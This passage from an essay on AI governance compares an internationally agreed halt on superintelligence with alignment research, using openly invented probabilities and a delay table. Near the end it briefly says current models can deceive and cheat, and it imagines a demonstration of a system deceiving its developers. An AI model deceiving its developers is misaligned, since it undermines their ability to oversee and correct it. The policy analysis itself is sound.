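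Not building superintelligence requires no discovery, and no theorem rules it out. Governments have already used treaties, inspections and export controls to restrict other technologies. The United States and China may be very unlikely to agree to a halt soon, but this depends on what their leaders believe and want, and both can change.

The slow pace of international agreement is an obstacle to stopping or slowing development. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than two decades after the first atomic bombs, and three summits in 2026 produced a dialogue and an incident channel. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Governments can sometimes move faster. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models,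 according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But it is far easier for one government to give an order to one company than for two rivals to agree to restrain themselves.

A halt would also need somebody to enforce it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. Officials with that power could abuse it, so a halt would need limits on them too. The same worry applies at least as strongly to a company or country that controls a superintelligence.

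The political route can be worth pursuing even if it will probably fail. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that governments agree to a halt at all, a 50 per cent chance that they do so in time if they agree, and a 70 per cent chance that the halt then holds. The chance of success is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.14. On the earlier figures, waiting until developers can show control is worth about 0.84 and building at once is worth 0.524. The overall value is then

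0.14 × 0.84 + 0.86 × 0.524 ≈ 0.57

The improvement would be the same if the chance of researchers finding a solution in time rose from 0.5 to 0.6. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, and someone who puts the chance of a halt at 1 per cent would expect almost no benefit from pursuing one. But probable failure is no better a reason to ignore politics than to ignore research.

### What delay gives researchers

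The two routes also help each other, most obviously because a delay gives researchers more time. Suppose a solution exists, researchers have a 7 per cent chance of finding it each year, and superintelligence is five years away.

| Delay for all developers | Chance that researchers find the solution first |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4 per cent |
| 11 days, like OpenAI's pause in September | 30.6 per cent |
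| Six weeks, like Anthropic's training delay | 31.0 per cent |
| Two years | 39.8 per cent |
| 20 years | 83.7 per cent |

The two short delays would do even less in practice, because other companies kept working. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two", which he thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The table gives less reason for optimism about two years, but he expects research to go unusually well now. He writes that studying the alignment of models in 2023 was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are capable enough to deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn much more from them.

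Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expects political will to make a large difference. According to Transformer, he has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, and that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". The AI researcher Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer.

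Technical research can also help governments stop or slow development. If researchers could show which capabilities are dangerous, governments could set a better limit than one based on the number of operations. If they found a way to check what a chip had been used for without revealing anything else, a country could accept inspections without giving up its secrets. A clear demonstration that a system had deceived its developers might also make leaders less confident in control, and they might then need less trust in one another before holding back.
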